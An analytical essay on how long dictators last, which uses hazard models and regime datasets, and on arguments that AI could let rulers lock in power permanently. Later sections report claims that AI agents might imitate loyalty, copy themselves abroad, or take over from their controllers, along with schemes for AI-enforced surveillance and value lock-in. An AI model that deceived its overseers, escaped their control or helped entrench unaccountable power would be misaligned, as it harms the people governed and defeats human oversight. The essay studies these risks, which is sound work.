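# Does holding power make it easier to keep? Research on how long autocrats last, and what AI could change

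## How researchers measure how long rulers last

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a country whose leaders did not win power in reasonably fair and competitive elections, or did but then shut their rivals out. Dictators have ruled for as little as a few days and as long as half a century. To find out what makes their rule last and what ends it, political scientists have compiled lists of dictators that record when and how each took and lost power.

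Those lists now bear on a question about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers argue that a ruler who secured power for a few years could use AI to keep it for longer, and eventually for good. Testing that against history means asking whether dictators have become harder to remove the longer they ruled, and whether generals, crowds, old age or foreign armies removed them. Both answers depend a good deal on what researchers count.

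### Leader, regime and state

A leader is the person who rules. A regime is the set of rules that determines who can become leader, along with the group of people behind those rules. A state is the political unit that the leader and regime govern. A leader can fall while the regime goes on, and a regime can fall while the state goes on.

Iran has been one state throughout the last hundred years. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in 1925, and his son Mohammad Reza succeeded him and reigned until the 1979 revolution. Clerics then took power, arrested most of the old elite who were still in the country, and set up the Islamic Republic, led by Ruhollah Khomeini and then Ali Khamenei. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), count two regimes in that time, one from 1925 to 1979 and another since. They distinguish regimes by which group leaders can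 come from and whether that group can constrain the leader. In their view, neither changed much between father and son, or between Khomeini and Khamenei.

Khamenei has since died. The Week's *What is Iran's ‘Third Republic’?* (2026) discusses the likely succession of his son Mojtaba and whether a new political order is beginning. Geddes and colleagues count a handover within the same inner circle as only a change of leader. By their rules, a handover to Mojtaba would leave the 1979 regime in place unless the group that picks leaders also changed.

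Other researchers divide the same history into more regimes. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) split the Pahlavi monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of August 1953, which removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. Before that coup an elected prime minister held real power, and after it the Shah ruled personally. They think this difference is too large to treat the two periods as one regime, even though the same Shah was on the throne. They also count the eleven weeks in early 1979 between the Shah's flight and the declaration of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. A single regime of 53 years therefore becomes four, lasting about 16 years, 12 years, 25 years and 75 days. The researchers agree about what happened, but dividing the period this way lowers the average duration to 13 years.

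Measured durations also depend on how researchers code the end of a state. Geddes and colleagues note that five of the sixteen countries that were communist in 1988 ceased to exist as states within a few years: Czechoslovakia, East Germany, South Yemen, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. But *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the manual for a newer dataset of leaders since 1789, gives Yugoslavia and Serbia the same territorial code because Serbia was the dominant part. It does the same for the Ottoman Empire and Turkey, and does not count interruptions of less than 50 years if a state returns on similar territory.

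Studies also often treat an autocratic spell, meaning an unbroken run of years without democracy, as a regime. Spells last longer than regimes because one dictatorship often follows another. Geddes and colleagues find a median of 14 years for autocratic regimes, against 23 or 28 years for spells, depending on the definition of democracy. Autocratic leaders last about seven years on average before being ousted, half the average for regimes. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

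Mixing these up has led good researchers into error. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded from data on spells of unbroken autocracy that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the data could show only that crises do not bring democracy, because a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another would have counted as no change.

### Hazard and survival

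The basic quantity in this research is the hazard: the chance that a ruler who is still in place at a given moment falls in the next short period, usually a year. The words "still in place" do most of the work. The hazard in year 20 concerns only the rulers who got that far. If $T$ is the time at which a ruler falls, the hazard at time $t$ is

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t+\Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}$$

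The survival curve $S(t)$ is the share of rulers who are still in place after time $t$. It follows from the hazard:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the risk of losing power that a ruler has faced so far, and the exponential converts that total into the share of rulers still in power.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 10% a year. Then $S(t) = e^{-0.1t}$, and of 1,000 rulers who start together, about 905 remain after one year, 607 after five, 368 after ten, 135 after twenty and 7 after fifty. (These numbers are slightly lower if a one-in-ten chance is applied once a year instead.) Half are gone within 6.9 years, but the average tenure is 10 years because a few very long reigns pull it up. Survivors can expect another 10 years on average, whether they are in their first year or their thirtieth. A reign as long as Fidel Castro's is therefore not proof that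 holding power makes it easier to keep, since a large enough group of dictators would contain a few who lasted half a century even if none ever became safer.

Duration dependence is a change in the hazard with time already spent in power. It is negative when the hazard falls, so a claim that holding power makes it easier to keep is a claim of negative duration dependence. A falling hazard makes permanent rule possible only if it falls fast enough that the integral above stays below a finite limit. If a ruler's hazard starts at 10% a year and halves every ten years, the integral never exceeds 1.44, so about 24% of such rulers would never fall. If the hazard instead starts at 10% and declines as $1/(10+t)$, it reaches 5% after ten years and 1% after ninety. The survival curve is then $10/(10+t)$, so one ruler in ten lasts 90 years, but all of them eventually fall. With two centuries of data,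 researchers could not easily tell these two curves apart at very long tenures, which is where the difference between permanent and temporary rule would show.

The hazard in a group of rulers can fall over time even if no individual ruler's hazard does, because weak rulers lose power first. Researchers call this effect selection.

So far the hazard has lumped all causes together. The competing-risks method gives each exit route its own hazard and adds them up:

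$$h(t) = h_{\text{coup}}(t) + h_{\text{uprising}}(t) + h_{\text{death}}(t) + \dots$$

If rulers face a constant 10% risk of losing power each year, and coups account for 6 of those 10 percentage points, then 60% of rulers will leave by coup. Halving the risk of a coup lowers the total risk to 7% and raises the average tenure from 10 years to about 14. This assumes that the other risks stay the same, which is a strong assumption. Officers who cannot stage a coup may instead stand aside when a crowd comes, so some of the risk from coups would become risk from uprisings.

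Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, gives the best reason for analysing different kinds of exit separately. He finds that international conflict barely affects the risk of a regular exit, such as a lost election or a term limit, but significantly affects the risk of an irregular one, usually a coup. A single hazard rate for all exits would hide this difference. Leaders also have reason to care about how they lose office as well as when, since about 8% of those who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

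### What the main datasets count as an ending

Most findings on how long rulers last come from a handful of datasets, the simplest of which track leaders. Archigos, the standard list of the world's political leaders, including democratic ones, currently covers 1875 to the end of 2015 and records how each left office. Its coders call an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions and irregular if it broke them. They record a foreign removal only when another state removed the leader directly, for example by invasion. Mosaddeq's fall and Salvador Allende's in Chile therefore count as irregular, whatever part foreigners played in arranging them. As a result, the data understate how often outside powers topple leaders.

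For a long time, datasets on how rulers leave office gave detail only about violent exits. Licht (2022), in *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015*, objects that the leading data focus on dramatic exits and adds a classification of legal ones. Chatterton and colleagues subdivide the Archigos categories, so that removal by domestic opponents, assassination and death in battle no longer share a code.

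Svolik (2012), a book on the politics of dictatorship, uses data from 1946 to 2008 on authoritarian leaders and their ruling coalitions (the people whose support a dictator needs to stay in power). It treats the breaks that Djuve and colleagues identify in the Shah's Iran as changes of leadership within one long authoritarian spell.

Geddes and colleagues cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. In their data, a regime ends when its candidate loses a competitive election and the winner takes office, when force removes the government and a different regime replaces it, or when the ruling group changes the basic rules about who can lead. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat in Egypt, the regime continued because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Coups are harder to classify. Men with military backgrounds governed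 Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes there, because power passed from an alliance of populist officers and civilians to a junta of senior commanders, and then to one former colonel ruling with party backing.

The Historical Regimes Data, which Djuve and colleagues built, go back to 1789 and cover more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 states, colonies and other territories.

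| Dataset | Unit | Years | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos | Leader | 1875–2015 | The leader leaves office, by any route |
| Svolik | Authoritarian leader; authoritarian spell | 1946–2008 | The leader's departure; for spells, democracy or the collapse of central authority |
| Geddes and colleagues | Autocratic regime | 1946–2010 | A change in the group that supplies leaders or makes the main decisions |
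| Djuve and colleagues, Historical Regimes Data | Regime of any kind | 1789–2016 | Any substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power |

The word "substantial" in the last row sets a low threshold. Djuve and colleagues ignore a cut in the voting age from 20 to 18, but they count extending the vote from men to everyone as the end of a regime if elections are real. In the country-years that the two regime datasets share, they find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. Dividing the same history into 1.9 times as many periods makes the average period about half as long and roughly doubles the measured hazard.

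Which threshold is better depends on the question. The lower one suits research on how often the terms of rule change. The higher one seems better for studying permanent rule, since a dictator who rewrites the succession law and stays in power hasn't been overthrown. With the higher threshold, though, a long entry such as Iran's from 1925 to 1979 can hide a period in which the ruler nearly lost control.

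### How long dictators have lasted, and who removed them

Most dictators do not last long. Using Svolik's data, McGovern (2016) reports in *Dictators Who Dominate* that the median authoritarian leader between 1946 and 2008 served 3.5 years. The mean was 7.2 years, and only about 10% lasted 20 years or more. Many served less than a year, and excluding them raises the median to six years.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the hazard. If half of the rulers are gone after 3.5 years, the hazard averaged about 20% a year over that time. If a tenth remain after 20 years, it averaged about 10% a year between those two points. With a constant hazard and the same mean time in office, the median would have been five years, and only 6% of rulers would have reached twenty. Dictators as a group therefore show negative duration dependence, with the hazard roughly halving after the first few years.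 This estimate is crude, partly because some of the rulers were still in office when the data end, and it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to selection.

According to McGovern's summary of the same data, roughly two thirds of all dictators who served in the period lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. That means insiders removed at least about 45% of all dictators. Crowds, rebels, lone assassins and foreign states together removed at most about 22%, or at most half as many. The remaining third left by constitutional means, died in office or still ruled in 2008.

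Djuve and colleagues find that coups are also the most common way regimes have ended since 1789, when military coups are counted together with coups by courtiers or party members. The second most common ending is a transformation directed by the incumbents themselves, such as a switch from monarchy to republic. Unlike for individual rulers, a leader's natural death is the rarest ending in their classification.

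These shares change over time. Regime-ending coups peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, in the middle of Svolik's period, and have declined rapidly since, while uprisings rose in the decade before 2016 to nearly the levels of 1848 and the 1920s. A forecast based on the 1946 to 2008 shares would probably give too much weight to coups and too little to uprisings. The total hazard also changes. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year, but in 1848 about 20% did, including both old and new ones. The Habsburg regime in Hungary fell that year after more than a century, and a provisional government in Modena fell after less than five months.

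## The case that short-term power can be made permanent

No ruler in two centuries of records proved impossible to remove. Some writers on AI think this is weak evidence about the future, because past rulers grew old, had rivals abroad, and depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them. AI might free a ruler from all of these limits, even if he was still subject to them when he took power.

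### Lock-in escape velocity

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then use those 20 to develop the means to hold on for 40 more, and so on without end. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Each period in power only has to be long enough for the leaders to secure a longer one, so they never need a method that works for ever.

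If this is right, leaders could reach escape velocity well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. That technology would probably depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can do, at least as well and as cheaply. MacAskill thinks AGI is likely within years or decades, so he believes someone could reach escape velocity today.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had earlier described much the same process in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A dominant group might first secure just enough stability to last a few decades, and then extend that to a few hundred years. It wouldn't have to do all the work or have all the technology at the outset, and it could put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. Some of the work, such as reorganising a government so that it can continuously vet its most important AI systems, would also take about as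 much effort for a short period of stability as for a long one. Once a ruler has done that work, a lot more stability might take little extra effort.

Rulers would have reasons to keep extending their hold on power. MacAskill points out that power helps people protect whatever they value. Liberal and fascist governments, for example, might each fear that the other side would one day take over. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could greatly speed up technological and social change, which would make wars and shifts of power come faster too. If events ran ten times as fast, holding on for 20 years would take about as much stability as holding on for 200 years does now. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office for life might therefore need a regime far more durable than any past dictatorship. But the faster pace would also make the first ten years harder to secure, and any longer rule depends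 on getting through them.

Values or a regime could also become permanent while leaders changed as often as before. MacAskill's example of a world government is about leaders, but he cares more about whether values persist than about whether any individual or regime does. He suggests that the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have shaped the very long run, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal values in its constitution. Those values have lasted about 250 years, though no president has served much more than 12.

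### How AI could remove the old causes of downfall

The detailed argument is fairly recent. The writer Holden Karnofsky had also argued that AI could make lock-in possible, but in 2021 he admitted in *Weak point in “Most important century”* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues then wrote such a report. They examine what has destabilised the governments of sovereign states in the past, and whether each cause would still operate in a world with AGI.

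One cause is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a government without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries. But AI has little to do with this step of the argument. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one.

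Ageing and death also bring change, since a successor may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. An AI with the old leader's goals wouldn't age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. Life extension might also keep the leader himself in office. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most would still lose power for other reasons.

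New technologies and forms of organisation have also changed which values win out. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if society ran out of major things to invent. It might end much sooner if a ruling coalition were already dominant and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked, because a new invention would be unlikely to give a powerless faction enough advantage to overtake it.

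The remaining cause, internal rebellion, matters most for dictators, since insiders removed at least 45% of those in Svolik's data. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that soldiers or police launch, or allow to succeed, from rebellions that could win even against a loyal army. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did all the essential work, the regime would no longer need anyone who might turn on it. A rebellion against a loyal army would fail if the regime were strong enough compared with the population. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect that a dictator with an automated army could do without most of his supporters, but they warn that such an army could also make coups more likely.

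All of this requires AI that keeps the same goals for a very long time and acts on them competently. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might arrange this by training an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. The government would then put the AGI in charge, or build police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. The working systems would change as they learned, so the government would periodically reload the original to check that they still held to their goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

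A computer can store the goals reliably by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. It is harder to guarantee that an AI with undamaged data will keep the same goals. If its goals are a mixture of habits and intuitions, as human goals seem to be, new experiences could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions an institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the answer. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument repeatedly changed the AIs' goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

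Such an institution could probably also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher would cost about $88,000 a year for each person watched, several times what the average person in the world produces. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the same watcher would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues note that today's chips are approaching physical limits, but they expect AGI to make society much richer.

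### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues argue mostly about what would be feasible, and only briefly about what is likely. They assume a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power and can make any number of reliably loyal AI systems. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. No dictator in the historical data came close to dominating the world, and one who tried would face many of the dangers that world domination is supposed to remove. MacAskill thinks a single country could use AGI to lock in its own institutions. For the lock-in to last indefinitely, however, the country would have to dominate the world or stably keep its share of global power, perhaps because defence had become much easier than attack.

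The assumption also makes the technical problem easier. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve its goals and fend off outside disruption. They are less sure that it could build AI systems that share its goals and never drift from them. They know of no credible objection to the idea that it could, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They think a dominant institution could probably manage it, given time, because it would need only human-level AI and could use very slow and expensive methods without fear of competitors. That seems right to me only if the institution's dominance is already secure.

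 A ruler in a race with rival states might have to rely on his AI systems before he had finished checking them.

Finnveden and colleagues give one general reason to expect lock-in. If society has a fixed chance of entering a permanently stable state each year, it will enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year, for example, adds up to 63% over a thousand years. The chance might fall over time, but they reply that it could become permanently low only if something had already stabilised society to that extent. This is a fair reply, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent dictatorship, since the stable state might be one that reliably prevents dictatorship.

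Estimates of the likelihood vary, partly because people are estimating different things. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), a summary of his essay, MacAskill gives a chance of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, begins within ten years. He thinks many of the tools for lock-in could follow in quick succession, but is not very confident that they will. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century below 1%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. MacAskill's concern is broader than totalitarianism, since it includes a democratic constitution that AI enforces for ever.

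### What permanence would take

MacAskill doesn't specify what probability he means by "very likely", or whether it changes from one stage to the next. Whether power can last forever depends on both.

If a ruler who has been in power for 10 years always has a 90% chance of doubling his time in office, he has a 90% chance of reaching 20 years and an 81% chance of reaching 40. His chance of completing ten doublings, which would take him to about 10,000 years, is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. No known regime has lasted nearly that long, but his chance of staying in power still shrinks with every further doubling and approaches zero.

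Now suppose that his risk of failure is 10% at the first doubling, 5% at the second, 2.5% at the third, and so on. His chance of lasting for ever is

$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2^n}\right) \approx 0.81$$

Nearly all of the danger comes early. If he survives the first four doublings, which take him to year 160, he has a 99% chance of never losing power.

In the second case, the failure risks add up to a finite total (10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%), while in the first they add up without limit. Permanence is possible only if the total is finite, and the same is true of a yearly hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this condition to the survival of civilisation. Statisticians call the share of cases that never end the "cure fraction", a term used in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of research on human lifespans.

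Now take a ruler whose hazard falls more slowly, with the survival curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/10)^{0.5}}$$

His annual risk of losing power falls from 5% in year 10 to 3.5% in year 20 and 2.5% in year 40, and it never stops falling. It would be natural to conclude that he was digging in. But each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and his risk doesn't fall fast enough to make up for that. His chance of doubling his tenure is

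$$\frac{S(2t)}{S(t)} = e^{-0.414\sqrt{t/10}}$$

which drops from 66% at year 10 to 56% at year 20 and 44% at year 40. He becomes safer every year and still gets further from escape velocity.

The table compares the three rulers, each starting from year 10.

| Chance of reaching | 90% chance of every doubling | Failure risk starts at 10% and halves | Annual risk falls too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
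| Year 20 | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Year 40 | 81% | 86% | 37% |
| Year 80 | 73% | 83% | 16% |
| Year 160 | 66% | 82% | 5% |
| Year 10,240 | 35% | 81% | Less than one in a trillion |
| For ever | 0% | 81% | 0% |

To keep a constant chance of doubling his tenure, a ruler has to halve his annual risk each time his tenure doubles. The ruler in the middle column has to cut it by about three quarters each time, from roughly 1% a year between years 10 and 20 to 0.26% over the next 20 years and 0.06% over the 40 after that. Past dictators faced a much higher risk, roughly 10% a year as estimated from Svolik's data, which gives a dictator in year 10 only a 37% chance of reaching year 20.

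Even if historical data showed a steady chance of doubling one's time in power, that wouldn't show that power compounds. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) works through a case in which each member of a group faces a constant risk, with the risks spread evenly across members between zero and some maximum. Over time, the survivors' chance of doubling their age settles at about 50%, although none of them becomes safer. Selection again explains the pattern, since members at higher risk tend to drop out sooner. The pattern depends on some members having a risk arbitrarily close to zero, and it eventually fades if everyone faces at least some minimum risk.

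Even rule that is certain to end could last so long that its subjects would have no reason to care that it was temporary. Suppose that a ruler's risk of falling is 10% during the first doubling of his time in power, then a half of that during the second, a third during the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so he will eventually fall. But he has a 74% chance of surviving ten doublings and a 59% chance of surviving a hundred, by which time he would have ruled for about $10^{31}$ years.

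A more practical obstacle is any risk that stays constant. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) considers data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a given year. If the owner adds one drive a year and restores any that fail, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If there is any fixed yearly chance that something destroys them all at once, the chance of the data lasting forever is zero.

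Keeping copies of a loyal AI in many places has the same weakness. It protects against fires and earthquakes, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. If the chance of a fatal shared failure were one in 10,000 a year, the institution would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

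To last for ever, a ruler would have to keep reducing even the risks that all his systems share. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution would learn from each mistake it noticed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of civilisation, people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, which can reduce risk fast enough to keep the total over all time finite. A ruler might spend growing wealth on his own security in the same way. But this mechanism relies on continued growth, whereas Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability in a society that is willing to stagnate. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, stagnation fixes the yearly risk at its current level, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. If a ruler's risk of losing power works similarly, freezing technology to protect his goals could stop that risk from falling,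 so that he eventually loses power.

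## The case that rulers remain replaceable

Rulers may become safer over time, but if even a small constant risk of losing power remains, every ruler eventually falls. That could take thousands of years, so the more useful arguments for doubting that AI could make rule permanent are about whether time in power protects rulers at all, and whether AI would help them.

### Long-lived rulers may have been safe from the start

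Some dictators start with a disciplined party, plenty of oil money and a divided opposition, while others start with a mutinous army and an empty treasury. Most of the second group lose power early, so the rulers who remain after twenty years may have been just as safe in their first year.

The compounding argument holds only if the extra years themselves make a ruler safer. If the risk of losing power falls over time only because weaker rulers lose it early, an AI system that kept a weak junta in power through its first decade would leave the junta as weak as before, and just as dependent on the system in its second.

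Time in power could plausibly help too. A ruler who survives a coup attempt has a pretext to purge the officers behind it, and he can replace other commanders he distrusts one at a time. But Grundholm, in *Taking It Personal?*, describes it as unclear whether concentrating power like this makes a dictatorship more stable.

*Will World Government Rot?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that age could even make a regime weaker. Large software systems accumulate haphazard changes until their parts are so interdependent that further changes are expensive, and their owners eventually replace them. Legal systems become more tangled with time, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether a global government would decay in a similar way. His evidence is mostly analogy, and some of it doesn't support the idea. He notes that a firm's risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, although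 older firms grow more slowly.

If selection explained everything in the historical data, time in power would never have protected any ruler, but writers on lock-in would lose only a precedent. MacAskill's argument could still be right, because it relies on tools that no past dictator had.

### Blocking one exit can open another

Svolik emphasises that a dictator faces threats from the masses he rules and from the elites he rules with. Foreign states may threaten him as well. According to the substitution argument, measures against one of these threats tend to make another worse, because they use up something he also needs against the other.

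Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, argues that African leaders who fear coups weaken their own armies to stay in power. He finds that states with more rival armed forces to guard against coups are significantly more likely to face civil conflict.

Another is a share in government. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asks why African rulers shut out rival ethnic groups when this risks civil war. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of his later book, bringing those groups in may make civil war less likely, but it leaves less for the existing members of the ruling coalition, who then have more reason to stage a coup. Smith (2022), a political scientist at New York University, describes a theory with a similar conflict. It predicts that a leader will widen his coalition if he mainly fears revolt and shrink it if he mainly fears a coup, but a leader who fears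 both can't do both at once.

Caplan (2005), writing on the economics site Econlib, described a dilemma for totalitarian states. To last, such a state needs future leaders who still believe in the system. They may lose that belief if they are exposed to freer countries, but if the state shuts them off from those countries, it falls dangerously behind its rivals.

Plotters can also change their methods. According to a summary by the textbook site PoliSciData, Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright found that in autocracies between 1946 and 2010, rivals of rulers with little personal power used coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime. As rulers' personal power grew, rivals turned to coups that changed the regime, and then increasingly to assassination.

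How much any of this matters depends on the rate of substitution. Suppose a ruler cuts his yearly risk of a coup by $\Delta$, and his other risks rise by $s\Delta$ as a result. His total risk then falls by

$$(1-s)\Delta$$

The earlier example of a ruler who halves his coup risk, and so lasts about 14 years on average instead of 10, assumes that $s$ is 0. If $s$ is 0.5, his total yearly risk falls only from 10% to 8.5%, and he lasts just under 12 years on average. If $s$ is 1, he gains no time, and if it is higher, he shortens his rule.

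The general substitution argument is that $s$ is usually well above zero. Researchers could test it by comparing rulers who initially faced similar dangers. If those who adopted one kind of coup-proofing lost power to fewer coups than the others, and to no more uprisings, rebels or invasions, $s$ would be about zero for that kind. If the same held for most kinds, the general argument would be wrong.

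The share of rulers who leave by each route can't show whether other routes, such as uprisings, have replaced coups. In the example with no substitution, coups fall from 60% of exits to 43%, and the other routes together rise from 40% to 57%, although none of them has become more dangerous to rulers.

Powell's finding is about civil conflict, which need not remove the ruler. A leader may reasonably prefer a distant rebellion to a coup plot, and Powell's subtitle refers to "the strategic logic of tolerating rebellion". Coup-proofing could cause more wars and still lengthen a leader's rule. Some countries may also be prone to both coups and rebellions, and their rulers may adopt more coup-proofing as a result.

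Some measures may reduce several dangers at once. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2023) argues that when a dictator personally controls the security forces, protesters are less likely to mount a major nonviolent uprising, and the forces are more likely to repress the protests that do occur. If the same control also protects him from his officers, $s$ is negative, and he gains more than the fall in coup risk alone.

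Foreign threats can also help a ruler at home. In McMahon and Slantchev's model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), officers who consider overthrowing the government also have to worry about defeating the country's enemy, so a stronger enemy makes them more loyal. In Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson's model in *Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (2020), foreign threats likewise raise an autocrat's chance of keeping power. They may push him to strengthen domestic security, or he may use the prospect of foreign intervention to deter opponents at home. Models like these can't show how often this happens. But if they are right, a world government would lose this help by having no foreign enemies, whereas writers on lock-in count the absence of such enemies as a pure gain.

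Many of these dangers depend on what soldiers do. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) points out that an army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by failing to stop an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler unless the rebels threaten everyone in the elite. Machines would have no careers to protect. If they were both competent and loyal, a ruler could defend himself against his officers and the public at the same time, and one danger might replace another much less often than in past dictatorships.

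### A ruler would have to trust his AI

The legal theorist Scott Veitch doubts that machines would be loyal. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. "A-legality" refers to a kind of power that the law can't classify as either legal or illegal, and so can't hold to account. Veitch argues that the methods of security services work only on human beings, so having strong services and few restraints on using them would not make authoritarian states better than democracies at controlling such power.

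A police state can jail dissidents and deter others with the threat of jail, but it can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. The agent may also copy itself or move abroad. A ruler also can't appeal to an agent's patriotism or sense of honour. An agent can imitate loyalty, but Veitch expects regimes to find they can't rely on this as autonomous systems develop in unpredictable ways. Foreign governments and other AI agents could also hack the systems remotely.

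Veitch adds that AI also poses an economic danger to autocrats. Many authoritarian governments justify their rule by delivering growth, and the race to develop AI exposes them to the booms and busts of the world economy. If AI does deliver growth, it will do so partly by making workers less valuable. The regime would then have many redundant and disaffected citizens, just as its usual ways of managing them become outdated.

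The companies that supply AI could also become rivals. Veitch cites the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, who said in 2021 that its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". Although this example comes from a democracy, Veitch considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable to losing control of AI. A dictator who depended on one company or a few engineers to run his security forces would have a new group of insiders who could turn on him.

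The argument about punishment is weaker than it looks. Rulers threaten people partly because they can't reprogram them, but developers can retrain, restrict or delete an AI system. They can also test it beforehand in many simulated crises, which no dictator could do with a general. The argument depends on whether these methods work well enough, and Veitch mostly assumes they won't. His article is legal philosophy and has no data on how regimes that use AI have fared. It is also unclear how dangerous redundant citizens would be to rulers, since people without work have more to be angry about but can't threaten to strike.

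*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. It says that if developers kept building more capable systems while making little progress on controlling them, AI systems with goals of their own could end up ruling the world. So if Veitch is right that loyal AI is impossible, a dictator might well lose power, but the AI systems that replaced him could be harder to remove than he was.

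### Karnofsky, Hanson and the problem of rivals

Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but has looked for weak points in his own case for it. He lists what stopped past rulers from keeping their societies as they were. They died, new generations replaced old ones, and natural events such as changes in climate disrupted their plans. They could monitor and control only a little of what people did, and elected governments usually wanted to improve society more than to freeze it. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these causes. He is less sure that it would weaken competition between societies, since governments with advanced technology could still attack each other.

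This objection had appeared on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2021. Karnofsky describes it as implying that competition would fill the world with beings that must work almost constantly just to survive.

Karnofsky replies that a country that automated science even a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take control of the Earth. He also suggests that the major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy, or that settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. Even endless competition, he adds, could have a predictable result if the most ambitious and aggressive beings always spread at the expense of others. That result would determine what kind of society wins, but it wouldn't keep any particular ruler in power.

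The reply about a technological lead assumes that an early advantage lasts. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. People who own most of a resource have no monopoly on ideas for using it, and if they hoard it, others have more reason to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib are writing about liberal societies, where governments can also break up firms that become too powerful. A dictator can ban substitutes at home, and no regulator can break up his government. The argument applies better to rivalry between countries, because a dictator can't control research abroad.

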